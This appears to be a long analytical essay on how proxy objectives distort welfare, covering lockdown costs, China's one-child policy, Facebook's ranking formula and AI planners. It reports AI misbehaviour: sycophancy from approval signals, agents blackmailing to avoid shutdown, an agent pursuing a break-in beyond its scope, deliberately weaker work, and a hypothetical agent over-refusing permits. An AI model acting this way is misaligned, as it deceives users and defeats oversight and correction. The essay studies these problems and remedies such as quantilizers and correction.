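The economist Douglas Allen reviewed more than a hundred studies in *Covid-19 Lockdown Cost/Benefits* (2022). He argues that many of them overestimated the benefits of lockdown, partly by ignoring voluntary changes in behaviour, and underestimated its costs. To include losses that economic output doesn't measure, he uses Bryan Caplan's method of asking how many months of normal life people would accept in place of a year under pandemic restrictions. If the answer is ten, each person loses the equivalent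 of two months of life in a year of lockdown. Across Canada's population of about 38 million, that is more than 6 million years of life. Allen's middle estimate is that the costs of lockdown in Canada were 141 times its benefits.

That ratio depends at least as much on his low estimate of the deaths that lockdowns prevented, which other researchers dispute. The Royal Society's 2023 review concluded that distancing rules and lockdowns substantially reduced infections. The two-month figure is also uncertain because it is an assumption about a typical person. Someone with a garden and a secure job might give up a week of life to avoid a year of restrictions, while someone alone in one room might give up six months.

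Even so, an answer to Caplan's question would give a planner the figure that the other models lack, which is how much residents themselves think they lose by being confined. That figure would include boredom, loneliness and missed funerals, as well as whatever people think their freedom is worth apart from those things.

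## Welfare proxies in population planning, recommender systems and chatbots

The planners behind China's one-child policy had no estimate of how much parents valued a second child, and they relied on a calculation that gave that value no weight. Song Jian, a missile scientist, led the group that produced the calculation. *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2010), quoting a notice in *Science*, describes him as a Soviet-trained specialist in cybernetics, the field Wiener founded, and a protégé of Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser.

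A missile controller predicts the missile's path, compares the prediction with the target and corrects the course. Song's group treated the population in much the same way, projecting its size decades ahead and asking what **total fertility rate** (the number of children the average woman would have at current birth rates) would bring it to the right level. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that the formulas were identical to those for missiles and only the inputs changed.

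China had almost a billion people at the time. Song's group claimed that the best population for about 2080 was 700 million or less, and that reaching it would require a fertility rate closer to one child per woman than two. Rough arithmetic shows why such a target leads to a severe rule. Suppose 20 million babies are born in a year and the replacement rate is 2.1 children per woman. Three generations later, annual births would be about 17 million if women averaged two children, 7 million if they averaged 1.5, and 2 million if they averaged one. A young population also keeps growing for decades after fertility falls, because so many people have yet to become parents. Two children per woman might have been enough for a higher target or a later date.

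China's leaders wanted income per head to grow faster. A birth lowers income per head at once, because a baby adds to the population but produces nothing for years. Population size therefore served as a proxy for income per head, which is itself only a proxy for welfare. It didn't account for what parents wanted, and many rural families found having just one child unthinkable. Liang Zhongtang, a Chinese critic of the one-child plan, made that argument in key meetings and lost. Population size also doesn't reflect people's ages or sexes, and China later had a rapidly ageing population with a badly distorted sex ratio.

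### How much the calculation caused

Greenhalgh (2003), in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy*, traces the policy's core ideas to Western science rather than communist ideology. Her *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) argues that between 1978 and 1980 Song boldly and arbitrarily adapted work by the Club of Rome, known for predicting that growth would exhaust the planet's resources. Backed by the computers and prestige of defence science, he persuaded the leadership that one child for nearly everyone was the only solution.

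*Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015), by Martin King Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai, puts more weight on earlier events. China had already made birth limits compulsory after 1970, under the slogan "later, longer, fewer". Local officials kept records of women's menstrual cycles and pressed those with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions. Fertility fell from nearly six children per woman around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade, at least 70 per cent of the total decline up to 2015. China's leaders were considering a one-child rule by 1978, and Song's projections gave them a scientific-sounding reason for it after 1979.

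The two accounts are compatible. Whyte and colleagues cite Greenhalgh on Song's growing dominance of the debate, and both accounts describe leaders who wanted stricter limits and a scientist who told them how strict to be. The calculation made a milder policy look inadequate, but it probably did not create the wish to coerce people. Greenhalgh and the demographer John Bongaarts later found that a limit of two well-spaced children could have brought fertility to or near replacement level.

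The extreme policy also did poorly at first on the measure it was meant to improve. In 1983, the worst year, China carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, yet fertility fluctuated for most of the decade. One reason was that officials focused on the number of births and neglected the earlier campaign for late marriage, while a new marriage law made it easier to marry young. The average age at first marriage fell by about two years, which pushed births up.

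Enforcement later moved to more powerful local officials under a "one-veto rule". An official who missed the birth target could lose a promotion or a post regardless of other achievements, including a strong local economy.

Chinese officials have claimed that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced the figure to a study that extended the straight-line trend in birth rates from 1950 to 1970 out to 1998. This projected 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998, while sixteen countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory limits averaged about 22. The study estimated that 338 million births had been prevented since 1970; officials later raised the number to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980. Judging the policy by that number would credit coercion with much of the decline in births that rising incomes and education caused.

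### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts likely to start "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave well-being as the reason, writing that using social media to connect with people we care about can be good for us, while passively reading articles or watching videos may not be. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Unlike the developer imagined by Korinek and Balwit, who is also called Mark, Zuckerberg was at least publicly giving up some engagement for the sake of users.

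A computer cannot observe whether a conversation is meaningful. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021, Facebook gave one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a plain reshare, and thirty for a significant comment, then adjusted the score for how the people involved were connected. Before any adjustment, a holiday photo with 100 likes would score 100, and a post that starts a quarrel with 20 long comments would score 600. The documents also showed a commercial motive, since staff had worried during 2017 that people were commenting and posting less.

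Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among reshared material. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed what they published in response to the formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative. This is adversarial Goodhart, because the parties had their own goals and learned which posts the formula ranked highly. Some staff proposed removing the extra weight for posts likely to be widely reshared. An internal memo from 2020 recorded that Zuckerberg would not approve a broad change if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, even though the dispute was about whether that measure was doing harm.

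Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which in some countries had been growing for decades before the company existed. An executive added that people will exploit any such formula to some extent, and that the company had a team working on the problem. An experiment published in Science in 2023 by Guess and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, gives the company some support. Removing reshared posts from users' feeds for three months around the 2020 American election reduced the political news they saw, including news from untrustworthy sources, but had no detectable effect on polarisation. The evidence that the formula changed what people published and saw is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changed their politics. But the experiment changed only individual users' feeds for three months, so it could not measure what would happen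 if every party stopped tailoring its posts to the formula.

### Approval as a training signal

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more **sycophantic**, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honest or useful answers. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

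OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the cause in unusual detail. The company trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

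Changes that are harmless separately can add up in this way. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agreeable answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on accuracy and 0.3 higher on approval. If approval makes up a share w of the total reward and accuracy the rest, the agreeable answer earns more reward when 0.3w > 0.2(1 − w), or when w is above 0.4. Two changes that each raise w from 0.30 to 0.37 would leave the frank answer ahead when tested separately. Together they would raise w to 0.44, and training would favour the agreeable answer.

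When OpenAI tested the update, its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have revealed the model's sycophancy, because OpenAI judged the results partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to train the model. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

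OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of its own product, and the company did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up signal. The episode resembles the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, but here the proxy was the approval of real users. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its forum, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

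Later research suggests that withdrawing one update did not remove the problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, those who talked to a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Asking users to judge answers more carefully may not help much if the same effect that harms them also makes an answer seem good.

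### Whether language models endorse coercion for the general good

A chatbot that flatters its users imposes nothing on them, but a model used as a planner might have to decide whether to restrict some people for the benefit of others. Researchers have tried to find out whether current models' answers favor such restrictions.

Many of them borrow the **Oxford Utilitarianism Scale**, which Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) designed for people in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*. Earlier research had relied on dilemmas about killing one person to save several, and Kahane and colleagues objected that this ignores the altruistic side of utilitarianism, an equal concern for everyone. People rate the scale's nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five measure **impartial beneficence**, for example whether we are obliged to give a kidney to a stranger who needs one. Four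 measure **instrumental harm**, the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. One of these four, which is close to the case of the stay-at-home order, is that political oppression should be used "for a short, limited period" if nothing else can ensure the people's overall well-being and happiness.

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, put the nine statements to 15 language models from 2023 and 2024. They used six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, because models are sensitive to wording, and they asked each question ten times. They also wrote 90 new statements with GPT-4's help, had three experts check them, and got similar results from the nine models they tested on both sets. The table gives selected average scores on the original scale.

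| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |

Eleven models answered the questions about instrumental harm consistently enough to score, and only Yi 6B accepted it more than the lay people did. The human figures come from 282 mostly college-educated people, but *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* (2021) found similar answers on average among more than 15,000 people in ten Latin American countries.

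This is more reassuring about coercion in general than about oppression, because Marraffini and colleagues report only an average for each group of statements. A model that gave 1 to the statements on torture, collateral deaths and harming an innocent person, and 5 to the one on temporary oppression, would average 2, about the same as GPT-4. The models are also old by now.

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) is closer to the question of confinement. It asked models about actions that limit a specified right, then repeated the questions after prompts that favoured either government power or individual rights. Some models, such as Gemma 3 27B, changed their answers a great deal in every language analysed. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly resisted the prompts in English but not in other languages. A council might therefore be able to get a planner to approve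 a curfew just by describing the job differently or by writing in another language, such as Romanian.

Chatbots' answers depend on wording even when nobody is trying to influence them. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked four OpenAI models about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. GPT-4o answered yes 14 per cent of the time when he mentioned the problem by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?", but every time when he described the scene. Nine days before the 14 per cent result, the same version of the model had answered yes to the same question 30 per cent of the time. Himmelreich attributes most of the low figures to safety refusals triggered by a request for advice.

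The models endorsed pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley much less often. GPT-4o never endorsed it under any wording. Two models trained to reason before answering gave different results depending on the wording. o3-mini endorsed it 71 per cent of the time when Himmelreich described the scene but 2 per cent when he only named it, and o3 endorsed it 43 and 5 per cent of the time. He concludes that tests with a single wording are unreliable.

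*CORDA* (2026) found a similar pattern in models explicitly instructed to minimise total harm. They followed the instructions more readily when saving five people meant pulling a switch, and overrode them when it meant killing someone for his organs. The study suggests that the models may be avoiding words associated with harm rather than weighing the harm itself. If so, they may also accept confinement more readily, because a travel restriction is closer to the switch case. It is indirect and administrative, and can be described without mentioning violence.

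Models may also give different moral judgements in groups than alone. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), copies of the same model discussed moral dilemmas in pairs or threes for up to six rounds. When helping others meant directly harming one person, discussion raised the odds of a higher acceptability rating by about 80 per cent. All six models shifted in this direction, though GPT-4.1 did so clearly only in threes. Discussion made no significant difference when the harm was indirect. Human groups also shift, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences, whereas the models' shift seemed to reflect weaker adherence to moral rules or greater impartiality. A safety test of one model would not detect this change in a planner built from several.

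In ordinary advice, by contrast, some recent models strongly favor personal autonomy. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all scored near the top of the scale for personal autonomy, whatever the dilemma, and gave family duty less weight than survey data would predict. A single AI judge assigned those scores. A model that tells one user to follow her own wishes could also still restrict a whole city as a planner, because an adviser considers only that user's interests, while a planner tries to raise a total across the population.

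### Why answers may not predict conduct

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that tests of this kind give little evidence of how models behave when they can act. An **agent** is a language model connected to software that gives it memory, tools and a continuous stream of information. A questionnaire gives the model a short description that highlights the moral issue, offers a few answers and ends after one reply. An agent has to notice the issue among thousands of irrelevant messages, and its actions consist of small steps that may each look harmless.

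A hypothetical agent processes travel permits for the council and has a target for reducing infections. Nobody asks it whether political oppression is ever justified. It receives 4,000 applications a day and refuses any that carry more than a slight risk. After a month hardly anyone in the city can travel, though the agent never chose confinement as a policy. If it had first taken the Oxford scale and answered 1 to every statement about harm, its answers might have been sincere without influencing the refusals.

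The evidence that the gap matters comes mostly from other kinds of harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried out the same requests as agents. In another study, agents from all the leading developers used blackmail to avoid being shut down, in up to 96 per cent of cases. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young admit this evidence is preliminary and the question remains open.

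A model's conduct can also be better, or at least less obedient, than its questionnaire answers suggest. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models wrote worse essays, grant abstracts and other texts when the prompt linked the work to a harmful cause. After researchers filtered out open refusals, this work won 40.5 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. An AI planner with this habit might plan a curfew badly instead of objecting to it, and both supporters and opponents of the curfew would find this hard to detect.

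### What developers' rules say about autonomy

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. It warns against flattery and against encouraging reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection, but treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy, which is close to Mill's view of the man at the unsafe bridge.

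Claude's constitution relies on judgement in most cases but includes a few absolute prohibitions, which work like Nozick's side constraints. One forbids helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. It would probably not cover a curfew ordered by an elected council, so Claude would have to weigh the residents' freedom against their safety.

OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025 version) says that a model should not pursue goals beyond those given by its instructions and the Spec itself, and that enforcing laws or morality is not one of its goals. A model that followed this rule would not decide by itself to maximise anyone's welfare. The rule gives less protection when the council instructs the model to minimise deaths. Other parts of the Spec would then have to prevent the harm, such as its statement that OpenAI's models should not be used to undermine human autonomy.

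The April 2025 update is a reason not to rely on such documents alone. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the training signals rewarded it. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests of whether models meet them.

### Acemoglu's case against narrow metrics

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, thinks the training signals are the main problem. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, October 2026), he argues that developers train models relentlessly on imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement, completed tasks and test scores. He blames this for sycophancy, overconfidence and cheating. He sees the same problem in the July attack on Hugging Face, where one agent acknowledged in its recorded reasoning that the break-in was outside its intended scope, then continued because the task seemed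 impossible and other agents were doing the same.

Acemoglu suspects that the way models are trained makes this worse. Developers repeatedly adjust one large model for coding, law, mathematics and other tasks, and each adjustment may distort its behaviour elsewhere. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and compares it to a car with an impressive engine and faulty steering. The models are too complex and opaque for anyone to be certain of this. He sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. He recommends using simpler measures that are harder to game and confining models to clearly defined fields such as legal work.

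In its account of the sycophantic update, OpenAI says that better and more comprehensive reward signals produce better models. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) goes further and proposes training on users' long-run outcomes instead of engagement. It accepts that such outcomes are hard to measure and that following users up could lead to surveillance, so it recommends collecting minimal data from volunteers. Because a model trained this way might also become paternalistic, the paper says users should be able to choose how much it challenges them, see its reasons and overrule it. The paper concedes that these controls would not remove all paternalism.

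Acemoglu is right that a simple measure is easier to check, but it can still be incomplete. Song Jian's target was a single number for one field of policy, and it was persuasive partly because it was simple. A broader measure might have counted parents' wishes, but it would also have given the planners more weights to get wrong. OpenAI got its weights wrong when it added a signal for approval.

Acemoglu's proposal to confine models to particular fields is stronger, because it limits what a system can do as well as what it optimizes. A model that only drafts contracts cannot close a road, even if its developers chose its objective badly. The protection is weakest in fields that include power over people. An agent that handles only travel permits would satisfy his condition, but it could still keep a city's residents at home by denying them permits.

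## Ways to keep a welfare objective from extreme policies

A council could stop its permit agent from keeping everyone at home by adding a rule that any resident may leave home at any time. This is a **constraint**, a limit that a system must not break, no matter how much breaking it would raise the score. The council could instead give free movement a weight in the score, which lets the system trade movement for safety at a fixed rate. Both methods repair the objective, while most other remedies leave the faulty objective in place and restrain the system that pursues it.

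### Missing terms and fixed limits

In the model city, the death-count system would cut movement to whatever floor the council set. A floor of 0.75 would give the best possible result, and any floor below 0.5 would leave residents worse off than having no restrictions.

A floor also works better than a weight when every trip carries the same risk. In that version of the city, setting the weight on movement slightly too low closed the city completely, whereas a floor of 0.9 would reduce residents' welfare by only a tenth.

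The wording of the limit matters as much as the number. A system could satisfy an average floor of 0.75 by permanently locking up a quarter of the residents and leaving the rest alone. A right that belongs to each resident rules this out, but the system can still cancel the buses, lock the parks and ban visitors. These measures might lower the death count, and none stops anyone from stepping outside. The council could forbid each one as it appeared. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch a particular failure after identifying it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly argue that constraints in general only shift the difficulty from designing a reward function to choosing limits and weights.

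Exceptions are another problem. An absolute right to leave home would have prevented the quarantine of Mary Mallon, who was spreading typhoid. If the council allows confinement in an emergency, somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency, and the council will probably rely on the system's own forecasts.

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* suggests starting with the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, expressed in formal terms. People have already agreed on these limits and courts have interpreted many of them, so designers would not have to invent their own. The proposal would also score people's agency, meaning their control over their own future, separately from everything else. An action would incur a penalty for each goal it put out of someone's reach, and designers could set the penalty so high that no such loss was acceptable.

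A commenter on the proposal objected to the separation, arguing that people typically value having several good options, so a system that had learned human values should protect those options without a special term. The reply was that human values are flexible, and that ordinary optimisation will gradually reduce people's agency unless agency has priority. The commenter is right about a system that has learned human values correctly, but a council adds limits because it doubts that its system has learned them correctly.

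### Optimising less

A designer who cannot list every limit might design the system to optimize its objective less aggressively. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announces such a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. Its example is a system told to make money on the stock market, whose goal would not rule out causing a crash.

Taylor's alternative is a **quantilizer**. It ranks ordinary policies by their proxy scores, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how often people would ordinarily choose it. This gives a simple limit:

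chance of a policy ≤ its ordinary chance / q

Suppose city officials would propose a total lockdown once in 1,000 plans. With q at 0.1, the system chooses a lockdown at most once in 100 times. It reaches that limit here because a lockdown has the lowest death count of any plan and so falls in the top tenth. A system that instead took the best-scoring of 1,000 plans would choose a lockdown whenever they included one, about 63 per cent of the time.

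The limit on probability also limits hidden harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee that if the harm the proxy misses averages k under ordinary behaviour, it averages at most k/q under the quantilizer. In an invented example, ordinary plans do hidden harm averaging 20 life-years. With q at 0.1, the hidden harm averages at most 200 life-years, so if the top tenth of plans save an average of 500, residents gain at least 300 on average. With q at 0.01, the average hidden harm could reach 2,000, so the council would have no guarantee of any gain even if the top hundredth of plans saved an average of 900.

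The guarantee assumes that the proxy never understates a plan's value by more than a known amount. Without that assumption, a few plans with enormous hidden benefits could balance others with enormous hidden harms in the ordinary average, but the top tenth might contain only the harmful ones. Carey proves that in this case only imitating ordinary behaviour has a guarantee. If the hidden harm has a limit but the hidden benefit does not, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

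Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks, using human demonstrations. In one, a simulated hopping robot had to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In another, a car had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want.

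In all three tasks, agents that fully optimised the proxy exploited it and did badly on the true objective. The quantilizers did better than those agents. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Pinball was the only task in which the guarantee applied. The experiments support optimising the proxy less, but they give little reason to prefer a quantilizer to a system that copies people.

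Repetition also weakens the protection. If a planner makes a fresh choice every morning, with a one in 100 chance of a lockdown each time, the probability that it orders at least one within a year is about 97 per cent. For officials with a one in 1,000 chance each morning, the probability is about 31 per cent. A planner that chose one plan for the whole year would avoid this repeated risk, but it could respond only to events the plan already covered.

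The choice of which policies count as ordinary is just as important. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is safe because the heap is mostly good. It then asks where a trusted set of policies would come from. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses a quantilizer that treats all its options as equally ordinary. A city-planning quantilizer built that way would treat locking every front door as no less ordinary than mending a kerb, so limiting it to ordinary policies would not protect anyone.

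*Embedded Agency* raises two more objections. First, lowering q seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, so an operator will be tempted to keep lowering it, possibly until a sudden failure. Second, a quantilizer has no particular reason to build other quantilizers. One of its ordinary-looking plans might be to buy a better planning system, which could be a maximiser. It is also unclear how to make a powerful system quantilize. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a proponent of the related idea of risk-averse AI called training a quantilizer an open problem.

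### Staying close to a base policy

A quantilizer restricts the system to plans that people already make. A designer can get a similar effect by subtracting from the score a penalty that grows as the system departs from a base policy. Developers already use this form of **regularisation** when they train language models on human feedback.

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee from the same correlation that they use to define a proxy. They measure departure by the chi-squared divergence, χ², between how often the agent and the base policy encounter each situation and take each action there. The divergence is zero if the two match exactly, and it becomes very large if the agent often does things that the base policy rarely does. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and r as the correlation between proxy and true objective,

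true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

If the correlation is 0.8, the proxy gain is one standard deviation and the divergence is 0.5, the square root is about 0.42, and the true gain is at least (1 − 0.42)/0.8, or about 0.72 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the square root is 1.2 and the lower bound falls to −0.25. The policy may still be good, but the bound does not rule out a loss of a quarter of a standard deviation. The bound guarantees some improvement only when the divergence is below about 2.8.

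A better proxy permits a larger departure. With a correlation of 0.99, the guarantee would hold until the divergence reached about 50. But that would not help justify a total lockdown in the model city, because the city's records contain no period without movement, which makes the divergence infinite.

The bound can also help in choosing q. A quantilizer's divergence is 1/q − 1 if each plan is a single decision. The table assumes a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores.

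| Plans the quantilizer keeps | Divergence | Average proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Top 30% | 2.3 | 1.16 | 0.30 |
| Top 20% | 4.0 | 1.40 | 0.25 |
| Top 10% | 9.0 | 1.75 | −0.06 |

The proxy gain rises with every row, so an operator who watched only the proxy would have no reason to stop where the guarantee is best, which is when the system keeps roughly the top 30 per cent.

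Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators. The usual method for language models penalises differences in the actions an agent takes. Their method also penalises differences in the situations the agent reaches. The table gives median true scores, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Simulator | Base policy | Penalty on actions (usual method) | Penalty on situations and actions (χ²) | Trained on the true objective |
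|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Every penalised policy in the table scored far better than policies trained on the proxy alone. The second penalty achieved about 84 per cent of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and 86 per cent with insulin, but only 11 per cent in the epidemic. The best penalty in the epidemic was based only on situations and scored −10.24, or about 21 per cent of the possible improvement. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they show each method at the penalty strength that worked best, which a designer who could not calculate the true score would have to guess.

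The insulin simulator shows why penalising unusual actions is not enough. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than usual each time looks almost normal at every step, yet the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a planner could refuse a few more travel permits each day than officials would, and the streets would be empty after a year even though no single day's decisions looked strange.

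The type of divergence matters too. If an agent makes some situation 1,000 times as common as it was under the base policy, that increase counts as about 7 under the usual penalty, which is based on KL divergence, and about 1,000 under the chi-squared penalty. The KL penalty may be too weak to stop an agent from visiting such situations when the proxy rates them highly.

Keeping an agent close to a base policy preserves that policy's faults. In the epidemic simulator, such an agent would keep many of the restrictions that real governments had used. If a city had kept its residents indoors for twenty years, a planner trained to behave like its officials would keep them there. The penalty for departing from the base policy also discourages good ideas that nobody has tried, which once included vaccination.

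### Penalties on side effects

A designer can compare the world the system produces with the world as it was, or as it would have been without the system, instead of comparing the system's behaviour with people's. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2017 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to penalise the difference between the likely state of the world with the AI and without it.

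Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the simplest case, a robot that leaves every attribute the proxy omits unchanged. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, provided that the proxy values the included attributes as people do. A planner bound by this rule could order better ventilation but could not impose a curfew. In the model city, where reducing movement is the only way to save lives, it would do nothing. Welfare would stay at 4,000, although a moderate restriction on movement would have raised it by 500.

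A robot has to hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers try to avoid the need for a list by penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably. Such a penalty also counts changes that people want. For example, a vaccine that saves thousands of lives changes what thousands of people go on to do, while a stay-at-home order changes little physically and officials can lift it the next day. A penalty that mainly measured physical or irreversible change might therefore rate the stay-at-home order as milder than the vaccine.

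### Uncertainty and correction

A system that was unsure what people wanted would have a reason to ask them. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues built this idea into a model now usually called an **assistance game**. In the game, a person and a machine share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those are, so the machine has to learn them from what the person says and does.

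A machine planner that is unsure what benefits people might have reason to defer to them. Suppose it thinks a curfew is equally likely to raise residents' welfare by 100 units or lower it by 300. Imposing the curfew has an expected value of −100, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the planner first asks a council that knows the answer, it will act only if the curfew would help, so asking has an expected value of 50. The planner would also have no reason to stop the council from switching it off, because the council would do so only when the curfew was a mistake.

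The planner's incentive to ask the council weakens as it grows more confident. If it is 95 per cent sure that the curfew is good, imposing it is worth 80, while asking a well-informed council is worth 95. But if the council gives the wrong answer one time in five, asking is worth only 73, so the planner imposes the curfew without asking. This is sensible if its confidence is justified, but if that confidence comes from a mistake about what residents value, the planner will ignore them when they most need to stop it.

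Inverse reward design, which treats the designer's instruction as evidence of what they want, also leaves a planner unsure of its objective, so its policy depends on how cautious it is. In the model city, suppose the planner thinks movement is equally likely to be worth nothing or 12,000 per unit. If it maximises expected welfare, it values movement at 6,000 per unit and chooses m = 0.375, which gives a true welfare of 3,375, worse than having no policy. A cautious planner could instead compare each policy with the present and choose the one with the best worst-case result. It would choose m = 0.75, the true optimum.

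But a planner that takes enough possibilities seriously may reject every policy, including the useful ones. If the planner also considered it possible that movement was worth 16,000 per unit, even the smallest restriction would do harm in the worst case, so it would do nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a setting in which a person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. They first show that the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the robot off immediately, because it might destroy a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain on the proxy.

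A better result is possible if the robot wastes nothing, so that whatever it takes from an attribute the proxy omits benefits one the proxy includes. The person can then build the proxy from the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, and small improvements in the proxy will also improve the person's welfare. The person updates the proxy as changes in the world make other attributes matter more. If the robot can also keep the omitted attributes unchanged, the person can reach the best possible state by having it give up some of the least valuable attribute for more of the most valuable one at each stage.

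All of this depends on the robot moving slowly compared with the people who correct it. The theorem requires this condition, which reflects Wiener's warning about machines too fast to correct. If the death-count system reduces movement by 0.05 a month, a council that reviews the results every month can stop it after five months, with movement at 0.75. A council that meets once a year will find movement at 0.4 and welfare at 3,520, already below its starting level.

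The person also has to know which attributes matter most at every stage, including those the proxy omits. This is easier than writing a complete objective, though it seems to require the same knowledge that people lacked when they chose the proxy. Few councils would think to write down the value of an evening walk, but they would hear about it once the parks closed. The robot must also leave people able to change its instructions, and an objective that rewards only a low death count gives it no reason to do that.

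Another objection is that the system may change the people who are supposed to correct it. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* describes simulations in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions with equal long-run rewards and randomly drifting values. An AI recommends the action that looks best, and the recommendation slightly raises that action's value, with 1/200 of the force of the random drift. Over 10,000 steps, the person comes to choose one action almost exclusively, even though the AI has a perfect model of the person's values and no aims of its own. The results are similar when the AI keeps using the person's initial values.

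The average reward was much higher with the AI than without it, so a satisfaction survey might have recorded a success. The researchers built in the assumption that recommendations change people's values, so the simulation illustrates the danger but doesn't show how common it is. If real systems have a similar influence, residents might slowly stop going out and then sincerely tell the council that nothing needs correcting.

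### Human power as the objective

A planner could avoid relying on residents' current wishes by protecting their ability to pursue whatever they might come to want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose making this ability the objective itself. Their system does not try to learn what anyone's goals are. It considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates how likely a person would be to achieve each one if they tried. In the version they tested,

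power in bits = log₂ (sum over goals of (chance of achieving the goal)²)

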